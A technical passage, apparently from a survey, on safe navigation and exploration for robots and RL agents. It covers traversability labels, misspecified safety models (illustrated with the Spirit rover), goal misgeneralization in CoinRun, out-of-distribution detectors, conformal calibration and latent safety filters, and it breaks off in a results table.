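Researchers can let a robot fall as often as they like in simulation. In *STATE-NAV*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a simulated two-legged robot called Digit walk over random slopes and bumps, recorded which steps came shortly before a fall, and tested which body signals best predicted those falls. The angle between the robot's body and the foot it was standing on was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with about 0.84 for vibration and similar motion signals and 0.77 for traction. A two-legged robot places its foot farther out when it has to catch its balance.

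A network learned to predict this instability from the shape of the ground and the commanded speed, using eight hours of simulated walking. STATE-NAV defines traversability as the fastest speed at which the robot should stay stable:

v* = max { v : q₀.₉₇(v) < 3 },

where q₀.₉₇(v) is the 97th percentile of the predicted instability at speed v. Suppose the prediction for a slope is 2.8 at 0.5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 97th percentile is then 3.55, which is too high. If the prediction at 0.3 metres per second is 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the percentile is 2.66, and the robot may cross at that speed.

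This resembles SPO-LF's rule more than a cost map does, because the robot must meet a limit even on its most direct route. But the robot can still exceed the limit of 3. Even in successful trials on the three easier courses, its highest instability averaged between 4.4 and 4.9. The 97% level applies to each prediction, so a long walk can include many exceptions. On ground where no speed meets the limit, the planner also assigns a very low speed instead of forbidding entry.

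Digit reached its goal in all ten trials on each of the three easier courses and in eight of ten on the hardest, where the other methods succeeded two to six times. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The trials were all in the simulator, so whether the results hold for a real robot depends on how closely simulated falls match real ones.

### A label belongs to a robot as well as to the ground

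Yoon and colleagues' comparison shows that a signal that works well for wheeled robots can be a poor warning for a two-legged robot. The labels also depend on the robot. In an example from Bonilla and colleagues, a heavy vehicle that crushes brush as it drives will label the brush passable, and a smaller robot that learns from these labels will try to drive through brush that can stop it.

Their own experiment carries this risk, because the labels came from an ATV and the test robot was a Husky. They conclude that labels from the robot's own platform can match or exceed human ones. The good results show that labels can transfer between two wheeled vehicles on a mixed forest and gravel route, but not how well labels from the Husky itself would have worked.

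Hindel and colleagues tested how well a model trained on one robot worked on another. In one area, the Husky's routes had an average effort of 1.11 with the model trained on Spot and 1.15 with its own. The Husky's model worked less well on Spot, whose average effort in the same area rose from 3.28 with its own model to 4.41 with the Husky's.

In a forest, the Husky drove over low branches without much effort, while Spot's legs got stuck in them. Their models learned this difference, so the Husky planned a shortcut through sparse forest and Spot planned a gravel route around it. When Hindel and colleagues continued training each model on the other robot's forest data, its preference changed to match that robot's.

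Even one robot can need several labels for the same place, because the difficulty depends on how the robot moves. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) criticises maps that give each position a single score, because a robot cannot use them to decide how to adapt its motion to the terrain. STATE-NAV avoids this problem by predicting instability separately for each speed.

In a generalised linear model, two robots with the same camera can share the features φ of a patch of ground, but each needs its own safety weights θ_g. Pooling their labels as if they came from one robot biases the safety estimates as well as adding noise. For example, a thousand passes through brush by an ATV would give a narrow confidence interval around the ATV's safety, and a small robot that used this interval would have a precise estimate of the wrong value.

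## What happens when the features leave out something that matters?

A robot can also get a precise but wrong estimate from its own measurements. Wachi and colleagues treat safety as an exact function of the features, so SPO-LF gives two cells with identical features the same estimate. If the cells' safety differs because of something the sensors can't detect, that estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

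### Hollow ground

Suppose a rover reaches a plain where every cell has the same feature vector. Firm rock lies under 90% of the cells, which have a safety of 0.9. The other 10% are thin crust over a cavity and have a safety of 0.1. The threshold h is 0.3, so the firm cells are safe and the hollow ones are not.

The average safety is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the designers first send an expendable vehicle to measure cells picked at random, the estimate converges to this average. The table gives SPO-LF's interval for a linear link, a feature vector of length 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with the estimate fixed at 0.82.

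| Different cells measured | Interval | All such cells certified? | Chance that the next new cell is hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 to 1 | Yes | 10% |
| 100 | 0.76 to 0.88 | Yes | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 0.83 | Yes | 10% |

Collecting more data narrows the interval but does not reduce the danger. After 100 measurements, the interval contains neither of the true values, 0.9 and 0.1, so it is wrong for every cell on the plain. The rover still certifies all of them as safe, and if it enters 20 new ones, the probability that at least one is hollow is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

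The value σ = 0.1 covers only measurement error. If the designers also count the differences between cells as noise, the intervals become about 3.6 times as wide. With the estimate at 0.82, the rover then needs 18 measurements instead of two to certify the plain, but it still certifies it.

A rover that collects its own data may produce an even more optimistic estimate. If hollow cells trap it, a rover that is still driving has measured only firm cells, so its estimate is 0.9. Repeated visits to one cell have a similar effect. A hundred measurements of the same firm cell show only that this cell is firm, but SPO-LF uses them to narrow the interval for every cell that looks like it.

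### The average and the next cell

For a linear link, the safety of a cell can be split into two parts:

g(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ + v(s).

The weighted sum is the average safety of all cells with these features, and v(s) is the difference between this cell's safety and that average. On the plain, v is +0.08 for a firm cell and −0.72 for a hollow one. SPO-LF assumes v is zero everywhere. Its interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

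A *prediction interval* is a range that contains the next case's value with a stated probability. It also has to allow for v, so it never becomes narrower than the spread between cells. On the plain, any 95% prediction interval for the next cell's safety has to include both 0.9 and 0.1.

The average is the right measure for quantities that add up, such as the energy needed to cross a thousand cells. But a rover that can't survive one bad cell needs an estimate of the risk in the next cell. To keep the risk of meeting a hollow cell to at most 5% over 20 new cells, the rover needs ground where no more than about 0.26% of cells are hollow. Showing this with 95% confidence would require checking roughly 1,170 different cells and finding none hollow, and that is almost twice as many cells as the 25 by 25 grid contains.

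A more flexible model, such as a Gaussian process over features or a neural network, would not help, because it also gives the same prediction for the same input.

### The Spirit rover

NASA's Spirit rover drove onto ground of this kind in 2009. On 8 April it took the panorama *Spirit Close to "Troy," Sol 1871*, about two metres from a place its team later named Troy. Computer trouble and other problems then kept it from driving for two weeks. On 23 April it started driving again, and its wheels began to sink.

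According to NASA's *Spirit's Look Ahead After Sol 1866 Drive*, a page of images from those weeks, a darker layer hid the soft soil until the wheels broke through, so the site was inconspicuous in a picture from 6 April, when Spirit was about 20 metres away. Five more drives between 28 April and 6 May moved the rover only a few centimetres in all, with wheel slip above 99%. The team then suspended driving until it had evaluated possible manoeuvres with a test rover on Earth.

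In January 2010, after more attempts to free Spirit failed, NASA announced that the rover would stay where it was and explained that its wheels had broken through a crust into soft sand. Arvidson and Bell (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, describe a thin, sulfate-rich crust over a mix of sulfate and basaltic sands. They report sulfate-rich deposits just beneath the surface elsewhere in the same hills, so Troy was probably not unique.

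Hidden soil was only part of the cause. In *A Heartfelt Goodbye to a Spirited Mars Rover*, a letter to his team, project manager Callas (2011) calls the soil an "unseen hazard" but also explains that one of the rover's six wheels had failed years earlier, so Spirit drove mostly backwards and dragged the dead wheel. Two other routes had proved impassable and winter was approaching, which left the longest and riskiest route. Spirit last communicated in March 2010 and did not respond to more than 1,200 recovery commands.

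People on Earth directed the drives, so the case is not a test of SPO-LF or any similar algorithm. It shows that moving closer doesn't always help, because even from two metres away a camera could photograph only the top layer. Features can also leave out the condition of the robot. A slope that a rover can climb with six working wheels may stop it when only five work, even though the image of the slope is the same.

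### How a small error grows

Identical features are an extreme case. More often, the features explain most of the differences in safety but not all of them, or their effects don't simply add up. In both cases the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no weights reproduce the true safety function exactly. Theorists describe how far off it is with a single number ζ:

|g(s) − φ(s)ᵀθ| ≤ ζ for every state s,

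where θ stands for the weights that make this largest error as small as possible.

On the plain, the best prediction by this standard is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for both kinds of cell, so ζ is 0.4. But an agent that fits its weights to the data predicts 0.82, which is off by 0.72 for the hollow cells. The fitted model can therefore be much worse than the best one, no matter how much data the agent has.

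The extra error comes from the weights. With a linear link, the model's errors at the visited cells pull the fitted weights away from θ, and this can change the estimate for a new cell with features φ by up to

ζ Σ |φᵀW⁻¹φ_τ|,

where the sum runs over all visits. The new cell's own departure from the model adds up to another ζ.

The earlier example had 25 visits to flat, dark ground with φ = (0.8, 0) and 25 to steep, bright ground with φ = (0, 0.6). For the flat, bright cell with φ = (0.6, 0.6), each visit to flat ground adds 0.03 to the sum and each visit to bright ground adds 0.04, for a total of 1.75. The estimate can therefore be wrong by up to 2.75ζ. Suppose ζ is 0.1, every visited cell is 0.1 safer than the best linear model predicts, and the new cell is 0.1 less safe. The rover still estimates 0.72 for the new cell, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.87, but the cell's true safety is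 0.445.

A hundred times as many visits would not reduce this error, because the sum would have a hundred times as many terms, each a hundredth as large. But the interval's half-width would shrink from 0.15 to 0.015.

The amplification also depends on where the rover collected its data. If it had learned about brightness only from cells with a brightness of 0.1, an error of 0.1 at those cells would change the weight by 1, and the estimate for a cell with a brightness of 0.6 would be off by 0.6.

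### The best possible amplification

A good choice of measurements can limit this effect. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) studies a learner that may measure any of k options, each described by d features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in the last formula is at most √(n φᵀW⁻¹φ), where n is the number of measurements. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the learner can always divide its measurements among the options so that n φᵀW⁻¹φ is at most d for every option, which limits the amplification to at most √d.

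If the learner accepts √(2d) instead, it needs to measure at most 4d log log d + 16 options, however many there are. With five features, this is about 26 options. If the measurements have no noise, the error is then at most (1 + √10)ζ, or about 4.2ζ. With the 384 features of the image network DINOv3, the error limit rises to about 29ζ, so an error of 0.01 in the best model could become 0.29 in the fitted one.

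Even this limit isn't guaranteed for a cautious rover. The theorem relies on measuring options at the outer edge of feature space, where some are likely to be dangerous, and the learner must know the features of every option to select these. A rover has features only for the cells it has seen, and it may measure only those it has certified.

Lattimore and colleagues also compared this with ordinary prediction, where test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In that setting, the average squared error is of order d/n + ζ², so ζ is not amplified. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be far off for particular cells. An agent that prefers cells with high estimates is especially likely to choose cells that its model overestimates.

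### When nearly perfect features are not enough

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* how badly an agent can do with features that look good. They imagined a decision tree with H levels and two choices at each branch, where one end state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. With 20 levels, the tree has 524,288 end states.

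Each state gets a feature vector that points in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, such vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. If the weights equal the feature vector of the rewarding state, the model predicts about 1 for that state and almost 0 for the rest, so a linear model with a small ζ exists. But the agent doesn't know these weights, and it learns almost nothing about where the reward is when it finds a reward of 0 in one state, so it has to search state by state.

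More precisely, an agent that is to find a policy within 1/2 of the best one, with probability 0.9, needs a number of attempts of at least the order of

min(|S|, 2ᴴ, exp(dζ²/16)),

where |S| is the number of states. This holds even if the features approximate the long-term value of every policy to within ζ, and even if the agent knows where every action leads. Du and colleagues contrast it with a 2013 result by Wen and Van Roy, which shows that an agent in a deterministic environment can learn efficiently if its features predict the best achievable values exactly. For agents that learn a rule for choosing actions directly, exact features are no protection. Even if a linear rule picks the best action everywhere by a clear margin, finding that rule can take a number of attempts of order min(2ᴴ, 2ᵈ).

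The same construction could hide one hollow cell among thousands of firm ones. A linear model would describe every cell almost correctly, but the rover would have to enter the hollow cell to find the weights that distinguish it.

These are worst cases, and the bound from the tree is weak when there are few features. With five features and ζ = 0.1, exp(dζ²/16) is barely more than 1, so the theorem doesn't show that the rover's problem is hard. This term reaches 1,000 only with about 11,000 features, so the result matters more for neural networks that produce thousands of features. However, Du and colleagues argue that their example isn't rare, because almost any random choice of features makes the tree this hard to search.

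Van Roy and Dong, and Lattimore and Szepesvári, replied in the same year. Both pairs found that the difficulty already appears in bandit problems. They also proved upper bounds showing that Du and colleagues' formula depends correctly on d and ζ. Lattimore and colleagues then attributed the pessimistic conclusion to the accuracy required. Getting within about ζ of the best option can take exponentially many measurements, while getting within about ζ√d takes roughly as many measurements as there are features.

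The two papers are consistent. In the tree, ζ is at least of order √(H/d), so ζ√d is at least of order √H. For a deep tree, this is more than the largest possible reward of 1, so an error limit of that size guarantees nothing.

The loss grows further when actions have long-term effects. For an agent with a simulator that can start from any state, Lattimore and colleagues bound the loss at order ζ√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, and they believe the dependence on γ can't be improved. When γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000.

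Neither paper concerns safety, and their agents can try a bad option without harm, but the limits on estimation error also apply to a safety function. Lattimore and colleagues also constructed a case in which a standard algorithm fails because its confidence intervals, which have the same form as SPO-LF's, ignore ζ. Widening the intervals corrects this, but the designer has to know ζ.

### What the remedies cost

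A wider margin is the simplest remedy. In the example with ζ = 0.1, the rover would subtract 0.275 from the lower end of the flat, bright cell's interval, reducing it from 0.57 to just below 0.3. The cell would stay closed until more visits narrowed the rest of the interval. The same margin would reduce the share of ground that can ever qualify from 70% to 42.5% if the estimates on a map were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

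The size of the margin has to come from outside the data. Poor predictions at visited cells can give a lower bound on ζ, but they don't show how wrong the model is where the rover has never been. On the hollow plain, any margin below 0.52 leaves every cell open, and any larger one closes the firm cells along with the hollow ones.

Designers can also add a term for the variation between cells that look alike. On the plain, the standard deviation between cells is 0.24, so a lower limit two standard deviations below the average would be 0.34, and the rover would still enter. Two standard deviations would be enough for most purposes if the differences followed a normal distribution, but they don't on the plain, which has a few very bad cells among many good ones. Whatever the distribution, at most one cell in 1 + k² can lie k or more standard deviations below the average. For k = 3 this is one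 in ten, which is the share of hollow cells on the plain, and the lower limit is 0.10.

That limit keeps the rover off the whole plain, so it loses nine firm cells for each hollow one it avoids. It can still use ground that looks different from the plain and varies less. Estimating the variation also requires measurements from some hollow cells, and repeated measurements in the same place to separate real differences from noise.

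The loss is smaller if hollow cells occur in patches, because the rover can then combine features with position. It estimates the average from the features, as before, and models v(s) with a Gaussian process over position. Suppose this process has a standard deviation of 0.24 and a length scale of three cells, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the rover again uses three standard deviations for its lower limit, it can certify the 24 surrounding cells in a 5 by 5 block from a single measurement of 0.9. Three cells away, the lower limit is 0.29, just too low to certify a cell.

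The rover can cross the plain this way, but only in short stages with a measurement at each stop. It can no longer certify distant ground from its appearance, although it can still use the camera to rule out ground that looks bad. The method fails when isolated hollow cells are scattered at random. Firm ground in one cell then gives no information about the next, and a rover that assumes a length scale of three cells will drive into the hollow ones.

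A better sensor lets the rover use more of the plain. Suppose a radar flags 90% of hollow cells and wrongly flags 10% of firm ones. Avoiding the flagged cells rules out a tenth of the firm ground. Among the remaining cells, 1.2% are hollow, so the chance of meeting one in 20 moves falls from 88% to 22%, which is still too high for a rover that can't be replaced. The radar reading is also a new feature, and the agent has to learn its weight before the rover can use the sensor. Someone has to collect data from flagged cells for this, which is dangerous because half of them are hollow.

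The remaining option is to test the ground by touch before moving onto it. Jiang and colleagues, whose SAEGT method assesses ground from the forces on a robot's legs, suggest sending legged robots ahead as scouts for wheeled rovers. If a touch detects 99% of hollow cells and never rejects a firm one, about 90% of the plain stays open and the risk of entering a hollow cell over 20 moves is about 2%.

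The main drawback of a scout is its speed, because it has to step on each cell while a camera can cover 49 at once. The rover would therefore explore less ground in the time available. Jiang and colleagues note that legged robots also have trouble on soft, cohesive ground. A scout may also be too light to reveal the danger, since a crust that holds under its foot could still break under a heavier rover's wheel.

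## What happens when a state is unlike those visited before?

The hollow cells looked exactly like firm ones, so the rover could not have detected them with its camera. As the rover travels further, it may also reach ground with features it has not observed before, in which case a confidence interval like SPO-LF's widens. Or it may reach a region where familiar features no longer indicate the same reward or safety, in which case the interval stays the same.

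### New features and changed relations

Suppose the rover has explored a region where flat ground is also bright. The two features in φ are again flatness and brightness. The rover has made 40 visits to cells with φ = (0.6, 0.6) and five each to cells with φ = (0.7, 0.5) and φ = (0.5, 0.7). Both estimated safety weights are 0.6, the multiplier β is still 0.61 and the threshold h is 0.3. A cell with φ = (0.6, 0.6) has an estimated safety of 0.72, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.81.

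The camera then shows a cell that is flat but dark, with φ = (0.8, 0). Its estimated safety is 0.48, above the threshold, but the half-width is 0.77, so the interval covers every possible safety value and the rover stays out. The interval is this wide because flatness and brightness were nearly equal at every visit, so the data determine the sum of the two weights well but hardly constrain either weight alone.

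Suppose the rover crosses a ridge instead. On the near side, bright ground was pale rock, but on the far side it is loose dust. The true weights there are 0.6 for flatness and −0.4 for brightness, so a cell with φ = (0.6, 0.6) has a safety of only 0.12. The rover's interval for this cell still runs from 0.63 to 0.81, so the rover drives in. The interval is still narrow because its half-width depends only on the features, and the rover has more data on these features than on any others.

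If the rover survives, refitting the weights to all visits corrects the estimate very slowly. The first measurement of 0.12 lowers the estimate from 0.72 to 0.71, and it takes 79 such measurements to bring the lower end of the interval for a newly seen cell below 0.3. Comparing each measurement with its prediction reveals a change much faster. A reading of 0.12 is six standard deviations of the noise below the estimate, so a single visit can show that something has changed, though the rover still has to make that visit.

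Researchers call inputs that differ from the training data *out-of-distribution*, and many detectors flag only unfamiliar states. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to transitions whose probability differs from that in training. A transition on a familiar slope is therefore out-of-distribution if the same action there now has different results.

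### A reward function that left out lava

An unfamiliar state can also have an unknown reward. SPO-LF measures reward wherever the agent goes, but many designers write the reward function themselves, with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies what a robot should do when it meets something its designer did not think of. In one example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She chooses a reward function that works well on a map of dirt and grass, but the robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava.

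Their method treats the designed reward as evidence about the reward the designer really wanted. Both are weighted sums of features. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

exp(κ E[ wᵀφ(ξ) ]),

where φ(ξ) adds up the features along a route ξ. The expectation is over the routes that a robot with the weights w̃ would take on the *training* map, and κ describes how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every possible w. Without lava on the training map, the weight on lava has no effect on the route, so −10 and +10 explain the designer's choice equally well. The weights on dirt and grass do affect the route, so the design provides evidence about them.

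The robot draws a sample of weights from this distribution and picks the route with the highest total when every step counts at its worst sampled value:

ξ* = argmax Σ min_w wᵀφ(sₜ).

If one of the sampled weights for lava is −10, each lava cell counts as −10, and the robot goes around.

In the simplest experiments, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In a harder version, it received only 50 raw numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear function to 1,000 samples from these three terrains. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that treated the fitted reward as correct drove into lava more often than one that planned for the worst case.

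The problem became much harder for both robots when the designer based the rewards on the output of a terrain classifier. The classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, which removed much of the evidence that the cell was new.

Worst-case planning also depends on which reward counts as zero. If the robot measures all rewards relative to one option, that option's worst case is zero, and the robot chooses it unless another option is better under every sampled weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The best was the average of the features the robot would have collected on the training map, which makes the robot prefer routes like the ones it took there. They suspect this worked because the training and test maps were similar.

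The method's main drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. SPO-LF can be optimistic about reward because it measures the reward on arrival, but the robot in the lava world gets no such feedback.

In another test, two sensors gave readings for each cell, and these always agreed on the training map. On the test map, one sensor gave lava a reading like the target's, and the other gave it a reading like grass. The design was equally compatible with relying on either sensor, so the worst-case planner went to the target that both sensors identified.

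### Following the wrong feature

A neural network that learns a policy directly has no such list of alternatives. If two features always accompany the reward, the network may learn to pursue either one, and the finished policy does not show that the choice was arbitrary. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in the video game CoinRun, where an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

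*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. This can be worse than losing those skills, because a capable agent can reach bad states that an incapable one would not.

Parts of the same agent may rely on different features. The CoinRun agent used one network to choose actions and another to estimate the value of each state. The value network gave its highest estimates at the wall where the coin used to be, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. In a maze game, they trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

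An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights, no training | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
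| ACE, pursuing two candidate goals at once | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the two | 71.7% |

An agent with standard training did less than four percentage points better than one that only moves right, and the difference may come entirely from avoiding monsters. ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, used images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals that matched "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". Aligned AI tested its own product. The best version also trained on levels of the new kind, which may explain part of its gain.

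More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them in any position. In the maze, however, an agent that had learned to go to the upper right corner kept doing so until the training positions covered quite a large region.

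*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may not rule out a wrong goal if few levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in 1% of training levels. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum can produce such an agent. If the goals conflict in 90% of levels after deployment, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss is more than 0.45.

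One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that falls short by at most 0.02 on the worst such level also falls short by at most 0.02 on any mixture of them. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind produced more robust agents than training on random levels did, but they did not always prevent the failure. The proof also requires that the conflicting levels be available in training, with correct rewards. For a rover, someone would have to anticipate the hazard and simulate it.

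A linear model with an interval would be uncertain about the moved coin, as it is about the flat, dark cell. "Coin here" and "end of level here" always occurred together in training, so the interval for one without the other would be wide. An agent that is optimistic about reward would go to the coin and find out whether it gives reward. The CoinRun agent in the original test could not have done this even with an interval, because it had stopped learning.

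### Scores for unfamiliarity

A design matrix W can reveal an uncovered direction if the features stay fixed. When a network learns its own features, designers usually add a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe eight detectors. Four common types are:

| Score | The score is high if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Several networks with the same training data make different predictions | The networks can agree and all be wrong |
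| Density | Few training examples resemble the input | Gets worse as the number of features grows |
| Reconstruction error | A network that learned to compress and restore familiar inputs restores this one badly | Some networks restore unfamiliar inputs well too |
| Prediction error | The next state differs from the one a learned model predicted | Needs a good model, and a result to compare |

None of these scores is guaranteed to be high for a new input, and they differ in what they can detect. Mittag and colleagues tested their eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of disturbance. Several accurately identified corrupted observations and sudden changes in conditions, but delayed observations and changes in the effect of an action were still difficult to detect. In those two cases, each observation can look normal by itself.

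A score can also fail because the model it relies on wrongly predicts that an action will lead to a familiar state. Many robots use a *world model*, a network that compresses sensor readings into a list of numbers, the *latent*, and predicts how the latent changes with each action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that had never entered a certain dangerous region. When given actions that would take the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter based on a density score of the predicted latent alone therefore recognised just 56% of the unsafe states. Scoring the current latent together with the action raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%.

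### Conformal prediction

A score still needs a threshold, and *conformal prediction* sets one with a known error rate. Suppose engineers record 99 scores on familiar ground and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If the next score comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This limit holds for any score and any distribution.

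But it only limits false alarms on familiar ground. Lava can still get a low score, because none of the 99 measurements came from lava. Seo and colleagues give this kind of guarantee for their filter.

To limit how often a safety filter misses hazards, engineers have to calibrate it on unsafe examples. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this for a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. They set the threshold at the 11th smallest score from 598 unsafe actions, so that a new unsafe action has at most a 2% chance of scoring below it and passing the filter. A 2% limit requires at least 49 unsafe examples.

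The 2% is an average over all hazards like those in the calibration data, so the rate for one type of hazard can be much higher. One of the filters accepted 1.8% of unsafe actions overall but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the block. Its latent did not encode the block, although the block was visible in the camera image.

The argument about ranks requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the data would be equally probable in any order. An agent that chooses its own path violates this in two ways. First, each state depends on the one before it, so the steps of one drive are not exchangeable. Seo and colleagues deal with this by ranking whole drives. Second, the agent's choices depend on its past data and on the filter itself. For example, a planner might propose one action after another until the filter accepts one. If it proposes 20 unsafe actions and each has an independent 2%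 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 33%. Mootz and colleagues calibrated with random actions and left actions chosen by a planner to future work.

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) formally describes such feedback, in which the next input depends on the training data while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. If engineers know how much more often each kind of input now occurs, they can correct for the shift by weighting each calibration score by that ratio, as *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains. A score from a slope that the agent now crosses three times as often counts three times. Weighting cannot make up for missing data from ground that the calibration drives never crossed, and it fails if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

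*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal prediction extends in theory to data from any source, including agents that collect their own. The paper calls the general version exceedingly impractical to compute, but derives workable versions for some kinds of feedback. For data that drift over time, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses weighted scores, which reduce the standard method's loss of accuracy but don't eliminate it.

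### Filters that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

A *latent safety filter* checks every action a robot is about to take. It uses the world model to estimate how close the robot would come to failure even if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If that is too close, a backup policy takes over. LatentSafe, an earlier filter of this type, covers only kinds of failure that occur in its training data. Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, also counts a predicted state as a failure if the ensemble's predictions for it differ too much. The backup policy then learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known failures.

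They tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, with 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with a density score | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
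| UNISafe with total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Avoiding unfamiliar situations reduced failures by a third compared with LatentSafe, but the arm still failed in one run out of five. The version with the fewest failures also left the most runs unfinished. It detected unfamiliarity by the variance of the predictions, which is high for random events as well as new ones, so it often blocked familiar actions with uncertain results. Some of the remaining failures may come from familiar states, where Seo and colleagues note that a world model can also be wrong.

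In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested these filters on a simulated car. They trained a world model and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The images still resembled those from training, so the networks in UNISafe's ensemble made similar predictions, and its score stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The car also crashed with LatentSafe and with ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold by checking whether its safety estimates are consistent with one another. This check can miss errors in the world model because estimates from the same wrong model can still be consistent.

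The paper's own filter compares each predicted latent with the one the robot observes. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent prediction errors, and evaluates the action by the least safe latent in that ball. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately, the ball grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal tested four safety filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded movements in 480 runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, UNISafe prevented most of the failures, as their own filter did, because the movement was unlike the training data. When they fed the filters old images, their filter prevented failure in twice as many runs as the next best one.

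They set the radius with *adaptive conformal inference*, a method by Gibbs and Candès that needs no exchangeability. After every step, it updates its error allowance αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the intended share of errors, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next radius. After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT), whatever the data. With Cao and Bansal's settings for a simulated arm, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this is 17/T. The share could therefore be as high as 37% after 100 steps and would still be within the bound.

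Like the cumulative constraints described at the start, this bound limits an average over time, so any single step can still go wrong. The filter also caps the radius, and the theorem for the capped version does require exchangeable drives. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break this condition by causing recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration drives. They describe their method as reactive. Because it responds only after an error, it suits a car that speeds up some distance from an obstacle better than a rover whose first error is a fall.

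### What refusal costs

In a second simulation, Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model of an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often classified ordinary states as unfamiliar, and its backup policy kept taking over until the arm stalled. Stalling does less harm than breaking the vase, but a robot that stalls often isn't very useful.

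Some safe actions are refused because the features don't separate them from unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latents and actions, then measured what share of the safe actions fell in groups that also contained an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to reject every recorded unsafe action, just as a rover has to give up the firm cells on the hollow plain. The share was 96–97% for the world model's own latent, 94–96% when the world model also learned from safety labels, and 44–46% for a separate network that learned only from safety labels.

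They then ran the same planner with practical filters, all calibrated to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions:

| Filter uses | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| The world model's latent | 39% | 61% | 4% |
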